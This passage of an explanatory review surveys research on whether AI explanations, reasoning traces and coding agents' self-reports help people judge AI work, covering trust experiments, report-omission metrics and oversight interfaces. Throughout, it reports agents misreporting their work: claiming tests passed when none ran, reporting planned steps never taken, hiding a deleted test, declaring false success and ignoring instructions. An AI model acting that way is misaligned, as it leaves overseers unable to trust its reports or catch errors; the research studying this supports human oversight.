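| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest in the group shown only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, yet they conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer. They also write that only the arguments for and against reduced false trust below the answer-only level, but all four presentations did.

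The trace group accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often than the answer-only group, and accepted wrong answers at practically the same rate. With one-sided explanations, acceptance was 13.6 points higher for right answers and 3.8 points higher for wrong ones. These results fit slightly better than the trace results with the claim that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct.

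However, these differences are too uncertain to show that traces help. The researchers tested each presentation only against the arguments for and against, not the trace against the answer alone. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent suggests that the trace raises acceptance of right answers by 2 to 28 points and changes acceptance of wrong answers by between -14 and +14 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made several judgements and some people accept nearly everything. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could detect only very large effects.

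When people saw arguments for and against an answer, false trust was lowest and they rejected wrong answers most often. They made more correct judgements than with the answer alone (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). But these were two of twelve comparisons of how well people judged the answers, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Simpler estimates in the same appendix are compatible with no difference in either case.

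Arguing both sides might work because the case against a wrong answer may usually be more specific than the case against a right one. For the integral, which R1 had solved correctly, the case against the answer only listed mistakes somebody might have made, such as getting a sign wrong, because there was no actual error to describe. If this pattern holds, a reader could learn something from comparing the two sides without being able to solve the problem. Sarkar had suggested offering arguments for and against, with a clear statement that they don't explain how the model produced its answer. A larger experiment would be worth running.

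Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though the one-sided explanations came from a different model that had no part in producing the answer.

When participants found an explanation helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues interpret this as a sign that convincing explanations make people worse at spotting errors. However, participants judged each answer before rating its explanation, so they may have called some explanations unhelpful because they had already decided the answers were wrong.

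The false-trust percentages would be much lower in ordinary use, because the AI in the study was wrong half the time by design. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, false trust would be about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with the trace.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a theory that could explain these mixed results. They argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets that person verify the AI's answer. By their standard, an explanation succeeds only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

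Their main example is a maze. The AI says there is a way through, and the user has to decide whether that is true. With only the answer, she must trust it blindly or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The drawing doesn't have to show how the AI found the path, so it would be just as useful if the AI had guessed.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important than whether the user can check the answer. They accept that, over time, faithful explanations may help users build a mental model of what a system can do. But a faithful explanation can be useless for checking one answer. For example, a program might label a hostile film review positive and correctly highlight the phrases that led to that label, and those phrases would look like good reasons for it.

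An explanation can also let a user confirm an answer without letting her rule it out. If the path drawn through a maze runs into a wall, she knows that the path is wrong, but there may still be another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them proves little, because she would need to see the shortest path to each.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tests of explanations to see whether people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 tests, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer, and the combination fell short of that standard. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the combination met the standard. In the other three, the combination met it without a verifiable explanation, but it had also done so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld used their own judgment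 to classify the explanations after the results were known. They put written reasons in both categories, so the type of explanation doesn't make the classification obvious.

Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate trust, which counts reliance as right or wrong according to how the case turns out. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the AI predicts that both will repay. If only the first does, then by this definition the loan officer was right to accept the first prediction and wrong to accept the second, although he couldn't have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI was more likely to be right than he was. Their objection is fair for predictions about people, but it has less force for the exam problems, where the answer was already right or wrong and a careful enough reader could have found out which.

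Kim and colleagues' results mostly fit the theory. Sources gave people a way to check answers, and they were the addition that reduced agreement with wrong ones. Readers could also check explanations for contradictions, since they needed only arithmetic to see that 213 million isn't two thirds of 430 million. A consistent explanation full of unfamiliar facts gave readers nothing to test, and they agreed more with the answer whether it was right or wrong.

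But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened sources may already have been more careful, and most of them still answered incorrectly. Links can also reassure people who never follow them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they support the claim only weakly.

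The theory is harder to test on the exam problems. Palod and colleagues chose participants who supposedly couldn't verify the answers, so the reasoning traces should not have helped. If the apparent improvement is real, participants may have been able to verify more than the researchers intended, because following a worked solution is easier than finding one. On problems that people said they couldn't solve at all, participants who saw the trace judged 58.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer. We would expect this difference if the trace made checking easier, but with groups this small it could also be chance.

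When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, people got better at recognising doubtful answers, even though "I am not sure" gives a reader nothing to verify. This isn't a counterexample to the theory, because the theory is about people's decisions, and those didn't improve. Expressing doubt helps people see when an answer is worth checking, but someone still has to check it.

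Making an answer easy to check may not be enough either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in a model's answers about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on it did not differ significantly, possibly because they were short of time and edited little. The developer asking about delivery fees could be in the same position. A link to the tax authority's rule would let her settle her question in a minute or two, if the link led to the right rule and she opened it.

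## How much of an agent's work appears in its own report?

The coding agent's self-report about the tax bug is harder to check than an answer about delivery fees, because it describes an hour of work that the developer didn't watch. A coding agent usually leaves three records of a job: a plan, a log of its actions and a self-report. The agent writes the plan, for example to read the tax code, correct it and run the tests, and it writes the self-report at the end. The software that runs the agent logs each action, or tool call, as it happens, so this log, which is part of the trace, doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

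*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares these records in 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from a public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains the work of open-source developers who agreed to have their sessions logged. These developers are early adopters, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, so the results may not hold for other users or for agents that do other kinds of work.

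### Measuring what a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned, logged and reported step into six types, including reading, writing and executing commands. Suppose the developer gives the agent a smaller job, correcting how the shop rounds delivery fees:

| Plan | Log | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Read the fee code | Read the fee code | Read the fee code |
| Write a correction | Write a correction | Wrote a correction |
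| Execute the tests | Write to a test file, deleting a test | Executed the tests |
| | Read the fee code again | |

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions the report refers to / all logged actions).

Here the report refers to two of the four actions, one read and one write, so omission is 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so reports referred to about one action in eleven.

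Reports mention so few actions largely because they are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of the 59. "I changed eleven files" would count as a reference to one action, even though it gives the developer some information about eleven.

The second measure is how much of the log a reader could recover from the report alone. The reader was a language model, which listed the types of action that the report implied. Its score was

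2 × actions matched / (actions listed + actions logged).

In the example, the reader would list a read, a write and an execute. Two of these match, so the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57. The actual average score was 0.20. The score depends heavily on length, because a reader who correctly listed four actions from a log of 59 would get only 0.13. The researchers told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. An experienced developer would make such guesses and might recover more of the log.

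According to the study's abstract, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. This is nearly true of omission, which was 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A report that omits a lot is therefore a poor warning sign, because agents also write such reports about good work.

### Do reports follow the plan or the work?

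Agents often depart from their plans, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether their reports follow the plan or what they actually did. Divergence measures the departure:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan,

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with or without other steps in between. The example plan is read, write, execute, and the log is read, write, write, read. They share read and write, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

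Repair measures whether the report is closer to the plan than to the log:

repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report.

All three steps in the example report appear in the plan, but only two appear in the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = +1/3. Repair is positive because the agent reported a test run that it had planned but never carried out.

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports drift back towards those plans. They don't claim that agents intend to mislead anyone. An agent might use its plan as an outline for the summary.

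Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, though. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so repair can't be positive. If a report just repeats the plan, repair always equals divergence, as it does in the example. An agent that always repeated its plan would produce a perfect correlation without changing how it writes reports. That would be a bad way to report, but it wouldn't be drift. Recalculating the correlation with reports swapped in from unrelated sessions could show how much of it comes from the definitions.

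### How often reports are wrong

A report can leave out most of the work and still be accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, but its judgments proved unreliable. On 99 claims that they coded by hand, the model accepted 67% and they accepted only 36%. The model agreed with them little more often than chance, so they draw no conclusion about how common false claims are. They do give examples, including an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files.

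Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

Most of the false claims they describe came with real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the user's request was unfinished. Another reported that a new fix was running and healthy, although the health check had tested the previous version. A developer looking for signs of honest effort would have found plenty in both cases.

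Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether agents can build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that, on one set of tasks, agents that announce when they are done wrongly announced success in 75.8% of their failures.

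Newer models may do better. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than the company's earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. The 37% comes from a mixture of agents, so it isn't an estimate of any current agent's error rate.

### What poor reports cost

Tang, Chen and colleagues' *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) is the largest study of what goes wrong between developers and agents. It covers 20,574 coding sessions, including an early release of SWE-chat, so its data overlap with Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's. Tang and colleagues used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of "misalignment", meaning a breakdown that led the developer to object or correct the agent. The agent reported its own work inaccurately in 22.6% of these episodes and ignored an explicit instruction, the most common problem, in 38.3%.

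In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues reasonably warn that this doesn't mean agents are safe, because developers may have caught the problems before they did harm. Of the 1,504 episodes that visibly ended in a solution, 91.5% were solved only after the developer objected.

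"Effort and trust" is a single category that the model assigned from the conversations. Nobody asked the developers whether they trusted the agent less, so the study can't show how much of the category reflects lost trust rather than extra effort. A more serious problem for judging self-reports is that the study counts an episode only if the developer noticed and complained, so a session in which the developer believed a false report would look like a success.

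Yang and colleagues found that when users challenged a false claim, sorting it out took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction was surely about the software still being broken.

Reviewers also accept fewer contributions with misleading descriptions, but much of the difference comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests (proposals to add code to a project). In 1.7% of them, the description badly mismatched the code. Reviewers accepted 28% of these and 80% of the rest. But Copilot wrote more than half of the mismatched pull requests, and reviewers accepted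 3% of those. Without Copilot, the published figures imply acceptance rates of about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 83% for the rest. The remaining gap could reflect lost trust, or agents that describe their work badly may also write worse code.

### What should a summary contain?

A report can omit nine tenths of an agent's actions and still be a good summary. One that covered all 59 actions would be about as long as the log, and few people would read it. Human developers summarise too, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' descriptions of pull requests resemble the code changes about as closely as people's do.

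In the delivery-fee example, the developer needs to know that the agent deleted a test, because she might then refuse to release the code. She doesn't need to know that it read the same file twice. A measure of omission counts both actions equally. A better measure would be whether the report contains the facts that would change her decision.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reader could learn about an agent's work from its reports. The researchers stopped agents at four points as they worked on 37 coding tasks. A model then wrote questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and which risks remained, and model readers answered them using different records. Readers with the full record got 92.7% right, while readers with only the instructions and the agent's reports got 52.0%.

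The gap remained even when the work succeeded. In the 30 tasks that ended with a correct repair, the final scores were 92% with the full record and 57% with the reports, although the last instruction had asked the agent to assess the remaining risks. The gap was about as large on 125 questions that two models independently judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, where the scores were 91% and 55%. In one case, an agent found that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices under certain conditions, but its progress reports didn't mention those conditions.

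Better writing would close some of the gap. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, scores rose by about eight percentage points. Human annotators found that many reports mentioned the right subject but gave too little detail. Just mentioning a missing fact didn't help readers answer questions about it.

These results are better evidence that reports leave out things that matter than the omission figure is. But Xu and colleagues didn't test human supervisors, and models both wrote and answered the questions. A supervisor might ask about only two or three of these facts, or ask the agent for them. When asked, the agents could answer 93.6% of the questions, so most of the information was available to anyone who knew what to ask.

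Users can also ask for a fuller report from the start. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) ran coding agents on small tasks 64 times, and every run produced correct work. With an ordinary request, 7% of the reports listed the commands the agent had run and none stated any limitations. When the instructions required both, 70% listed the commands and 80% stated limitations. The work took 38% longer, and the reviewers, who were again models, rated the evidence as more sufficient but were hardly more inclined to accept the work. Because every run was correct, the study can't show whether fuller reports help people reject bad work. A required section on limitations may also contain little useful information when the repair is small and sound.

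Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, propose a more specific summary of what a reviewer would want to know. It should state whether the agent saw the failure before it began editing, which approaches it abandoned and which checks it ran after its last edit. It should also state whether those checks were the project's own tests or a script the agent had written, and whether the agent changed the checks between runs. For the tax bug, that last detail could have alerted the developer to the deleted test. They would keep the agent's reasons separate from what the log establishes, which is sensible because reasoning traces often leave out what influenced an answer. They have not yet tested whether such summaries help reviewers.

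Any standard for reports has to cover both accuracy and omission. Yang and colleagues point out that if developers reward agents only for avoiding false claims, agents can do well by claiming less. An agent's report that "I changed eleven files" could be entirely true and still leave the developer unaware of the test.

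## What makes a long record of agent actions understandable?

The deleted test is in the agent's log, so the developer could find it if she read far enough. Finding such an entry gets harder as agents take on longer jobs. Public models' abilities in AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

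Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, who typically spent between half an hour and more than two hours making sense of an agent's work after a run. All 12 often or always felt overwhelmed by the amount of output. Many jobs have no answer that is easy to check, and for those the log may be the best evidence of whether the work is sound.

### Why a complete log can be hard to follow

People reading an agent's log usually want to know why two results disagree or which ideas the agent dropped, but the log lists events in the order they happened. A reader comparing two findings has to move between distant entries and remember the details, and a reader looking for an abandoned idea has to search the middle of the log, because nothing in the finished work refers to it. Suh and colleagues therefore argue that length is only part of the problem. A neuroscientist they interviewed built a matrix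 by hand, with brain areas as rows, task stages as columns and the verdict on each hypothesis in the cells. The matrix showed a pattern that the agent's separate reports had not made visible.

Even people who look at the log miss things in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

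The log can also be wrong. In another task, it recorded that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

### From requirements to an explanation

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, propose a method that turns a log into a written explanation but leaves the writing until last. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room in Lisbon for 12 June, for at most €150. The agent searches a booking site, opens one hotel's page, books a room and reports that the room is refundable. The page gave the address, date and price but no cancellation terms. The method would go through this log as follows:

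1. Arrange the log into standard steps, keeping what the agent wrote apart from what its tools returned.
2. Split the goal into requirements that someone could check independently. Here there are four: the city, the date, the price and the refund.
3. At each step, have a language model infer from the agent's next action which requirements the agent treats as met. Booking the room treats all four as met.
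4. Have the model find evidence for each requirement and point to the exact log entry. Evidence in the agent's own text, such as its notes, counts separately from evidence in a tool's output, such as the hotel page.
5. Discard any claim whose pointer leads nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry, then give each requirement a label that compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. Fixed rules do this, without a language model.
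6. Have a language model write the explanation. It receives the labelled report instead of the original log, and its instructions forbid it to add anything.

If the agent's notes mentioned the city and the date but nothing else, the report would look like this just before the booking:

| Requirement | Treated as met | Evidence in the agent's text | Evidence from tools | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
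| In Lisbon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| On 12 June | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| At most €150 | Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Refundable | Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |

The user would then learn from the explanation that the agent booked the room without finding any cancellation terms. The agent had told her in its own report that the room was refundable.

In symbols, the label for a requirement *r* after step *t* is

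*γ*<sub>*t*</sub>(*r*) = *f*(*β*<sub>*t*</sub>(*r*), *ε*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>int</sup>(*r*), *ε*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>ext</sup>(*r*)),

where *β* is 1 if the agent acts as if the requirement were met, and the two *ε* values are 1 if its own text or a tool's output supports that. This gives eight combinations, four of which are mismatches. "Ungrounded" is the only mismatch in which the agent assumes too much. In the other three, the log contains evidence that the agent doesn't act on. For example, if the hotel page had promised free cancellation and the agent had gone on looking for a refundable room, the label would be "missed external evidence".

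The rules are lenient about the agent's own notes. If the agent had written "this room is refundable" in its notes, the label would change from "ungrounded" to "self grounded", which the method counts as agreement between behaviour and evidence. A reader who knows the labels could still see that no outside source supported the note.

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 logs of agents that answered questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. People rated the explanations for 32 of these logs, which covered 12 questions. For comparison, the same language model also wrote a plain explanation straight from each full log. It managed this for 26 of the 32 logs, and failed on the rest even with 20 attempts. The table gives the share of explanations that people rated positively:

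| | Vineis and colleagues' method | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly faithful to the log | 100% | 54% |
| Includes the essential information | 94% | 73% |
| Satisfactory overall | 97% | 31% |

Plain explanations scored best on how complete they seemed. This is worrying because nearly half of them misdescribe the log, and a user without the log can't see that. Another language model, used as a judge, also missed much of what was wrong. Of 23 plain explanations rated by both people and the judge, people found 22% satisfactory, while the judge rated 83% satisfactory. A user who asked a second model to check the first one's explanation could easily be falsely reassured.

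Most of the benefit seems to come from checking the evidence step by step. When the model filled in the whole labelled report in one go, it got an average of 6% of the entries right, judged against reports made by hand. The full method got 82% right. The scoring was strict, since any mistake made an entry count as wrong. Still, nearly one entry in five was wrong, and such errors carry over into the clearly written explanation.

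The comparison used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, and a stronger model might write much better plain explanations. It also covered only question answering, where the requirements are fairly clear. People rated the explanations as texts, but nobody tested whether reading them helped users understand the agent better, catch its mistakes or trust it more appropriately.

### Showing the paths not taken

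Unlike a hotel booking, a research project often doesn't come with a checklist. A scientist who asks an agent why a technique fails may care most about the ideas it considered and dropped. Suh and colleagues interviewed researchers, who said they delegated less when they couldn't see an agent's decisions. The team then built Atlas, a workspace that shows a run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and each turn the agent took is a node. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred and ruled out, with a recorded reason for each one it ruled out. Clicking on a node shows what the agent did there and how the step was meant to serve the goal.

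Atlas also arranges the run's papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings in six ways, including a timeline, a table and a graph of which finding came from which experiment. The user can go from a finding to the decision that produced it and back.

Suh and colleagues compared Atlas with a standard workspace that had a chat panel and a document viewer. Fourteen researchers each submitted two of their own research goals, and the agent worked on each for about 84 minutes on average. A typical run left 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items, along with 22 deferred directions and 6 that the agent had ruled out. Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in the standard workspace, with about 20 minutes for each.

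Researchers gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for understanding what the agent had decided and why, compared with 3.8 for the standard workspace. For making sense of what the run had produced, the medians were 6.0 and 4.0. Median workload was 8.8 on a 20-point scale with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard workspace. All 14 researchers preferred Atlas for understanding the agent's decisions, though three found it easier to keep their place in the standard workspace.

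The standard workspace contained the same information in its chat log, which described every direction the agent had pursued, deferred or ruled out, but people often didn't find these passages. This is good evidence that a complete record can leave its readers uninformed. The directions the agent had not pursued were useful, too. After seeing that the agent had tested only two of its four or five hypotheses, one researcher planned to test two of the others.

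However, these are all opinions. Suh and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the runs correctly or caught more errors, and they warn that the ratings don't show either. One participant also thought the tree and the other interface were equally useful for deciding whether findings contradicted each other or answered the research question, since that meant reading the final documents anyway.

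Six participants went on using Atlas for about a week, and one caught an error. The chat summary had suggested that an experiment ran successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to get the intended dataset. Two others wanted to know why the agent made its choices but could see only what it chose. When Atlas does give a reason, a model wrote it, so it may not be the agent's real reason.

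### Faster answers and misplaced confidence

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could answer factual questions about a run. AgentGUI is a dashboard that draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. For each agent, it provides several views of the work, including a feed that separates reasoning from actions, a timeline of how long each activity took, and file previews.

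Eight people each studied two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the ordinary dashboard of the Hermes agent. In one run, the agent trained a program to classify medical images. In the other, it repeatedly revised the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. People answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the other dashboard.

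One person scored only 50% with the ordinary dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed. People taking the quiz also had questions to guide them, which someone reading a log normally doesn't have. And finding out how long an agent spent on a step is easier than judging whether the step was a good idea. Still, the quiz tested comprehension directly, and a better interface helped. Zhao and colleagues call observability "a precondition for trusting delegated agent work", but they didn't measure trust.

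Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people the harder task of judging whether the agent's answer was right. After the aquarium study, they tried three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong, people gave an acceptable verdict 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the checklist may have done better because its tasks were easier.

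People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. The flowchart showed mostly the agent's plan, and a plan can look sensible even when the agent makes a mistake in carrying it out.

For their last study, the researchers combined the checklist and assumptions with the full log, and linked each item to the entries and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged four with this interface and four with the ordinary log, then rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7:

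| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new interface, compared with 35 with the other one. The published averages also imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The new interface therefore didn't help them catch more errors, and the small gain came from accepting two more right answers.

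With the ordinary log, people were less confident about the answers they wrongly accepted than about right ones, but with the new interface they were equally confident about both. An interface that removes justified doubt without removing the error makes trust less appropriate. The size of the change is very uncertain, though, because each of the two figures for wrong answers rests on only 11 verdicts.

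The green ticks on the checklist may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the log recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. Vineis and colleagues' labelled reports separate the agent's words from its tools' output, which might prevent some of these false ticks. A useful test would be to give people these reports and count the errors they catch.

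None of these comparisons measured trust directly. The confidence ratings come closest because they show how sure people were that an answer was right, but people faced no consequences for a wrong verdict.

### What developers read instead

People at work may not open such an interface at all. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent's actions or reasoning as it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards, and much of it relied on shortcuts.

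Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the summary, the list of changes or the names of new functions for anything odd. When the work involved unfamiliar technology, developers tended to trust the agent because they couldn't judge its work. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

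One developer, however, read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Several were much more relaxed about prototypes, which is sensible because a mistake in a demonstration does little harm.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations, and they may have been good enough for the small tasks these developers delegated in mid-2025. They are riskier on a job like the tax bug. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often depart from their plans, so a good plan is weak evidence of good work. Passing tests mean little if the agent deleted the one that would have failed. Someone who reads a random tenth of a log has a one in ten chance of seeing the single action that matters. Developers improve on those odds by looking where they expect trouble, but the developer with the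 tax bug believed that her agent never touched tests, so she had little reason to look there.

The interviews record what people said they did, not how well it worked or how much they trusted their agents. But they suggest that a review tool will help most if it improves the quick look people already take. For example, it could list the tests the agent changed or deleted, which would take seconds to read.

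### One run and the agent's habits

Vineis and colleagues' method explains single steps and then the whole run, and Atlas lets a user move between the two. AgentGUI can display many agents at once, but people in the study answered questions about one run at a time. An account of a whole run is still a local explanation, though it can feel like a general theory of the agent because it covers hundreds of actions.

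Even a perfect account of one run leaves out some facts. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent whose search tool had a limit that didn't appear in its output. The agent couldn't know there might be more records, and a checker who compared its answer with the tool's output would have found no fault. If the booking site listed a room as refundable but omitted that the offer had expired, Vineis and colleagues' method would still label the requirement "externally grounded". In 1,200 test runs, adding the missing information to tool outputs cut some kinds of unsupported claim by 62 to 92 percentage points, though the new wording also included instructions on how the agents should behave.

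A log also doesn't show what the agent would have done under other instructions. If the user had written "check the cancellation terms before you book", the agent might have looked for them. She could find out only by running the agent again with that instruction.

Nor can one run show how often an agent makes a mistake. Suppose it skips the cancellation terms in a share *p* of its bookings, independently each time. The chance of seeing *n* bookings in a row without the mistake is

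(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An agent that skips precautions in one booking out of four has a 75% chance of looking careful in one run, but only about a 6% chance of looking careful in every one of ten runs. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants thought that with more time they could learn what the agent was good at by trying it on different requests, then concentrate their checking on the rest.

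Software could do some of that counting for them. If Vineis and colleagues' labels covered a few hundred bookings instead of one, they would show which requirements an agent tends to assume are met without evidence. A user who knew that her agent often skips cancellation terms could check them first, without reading the log.
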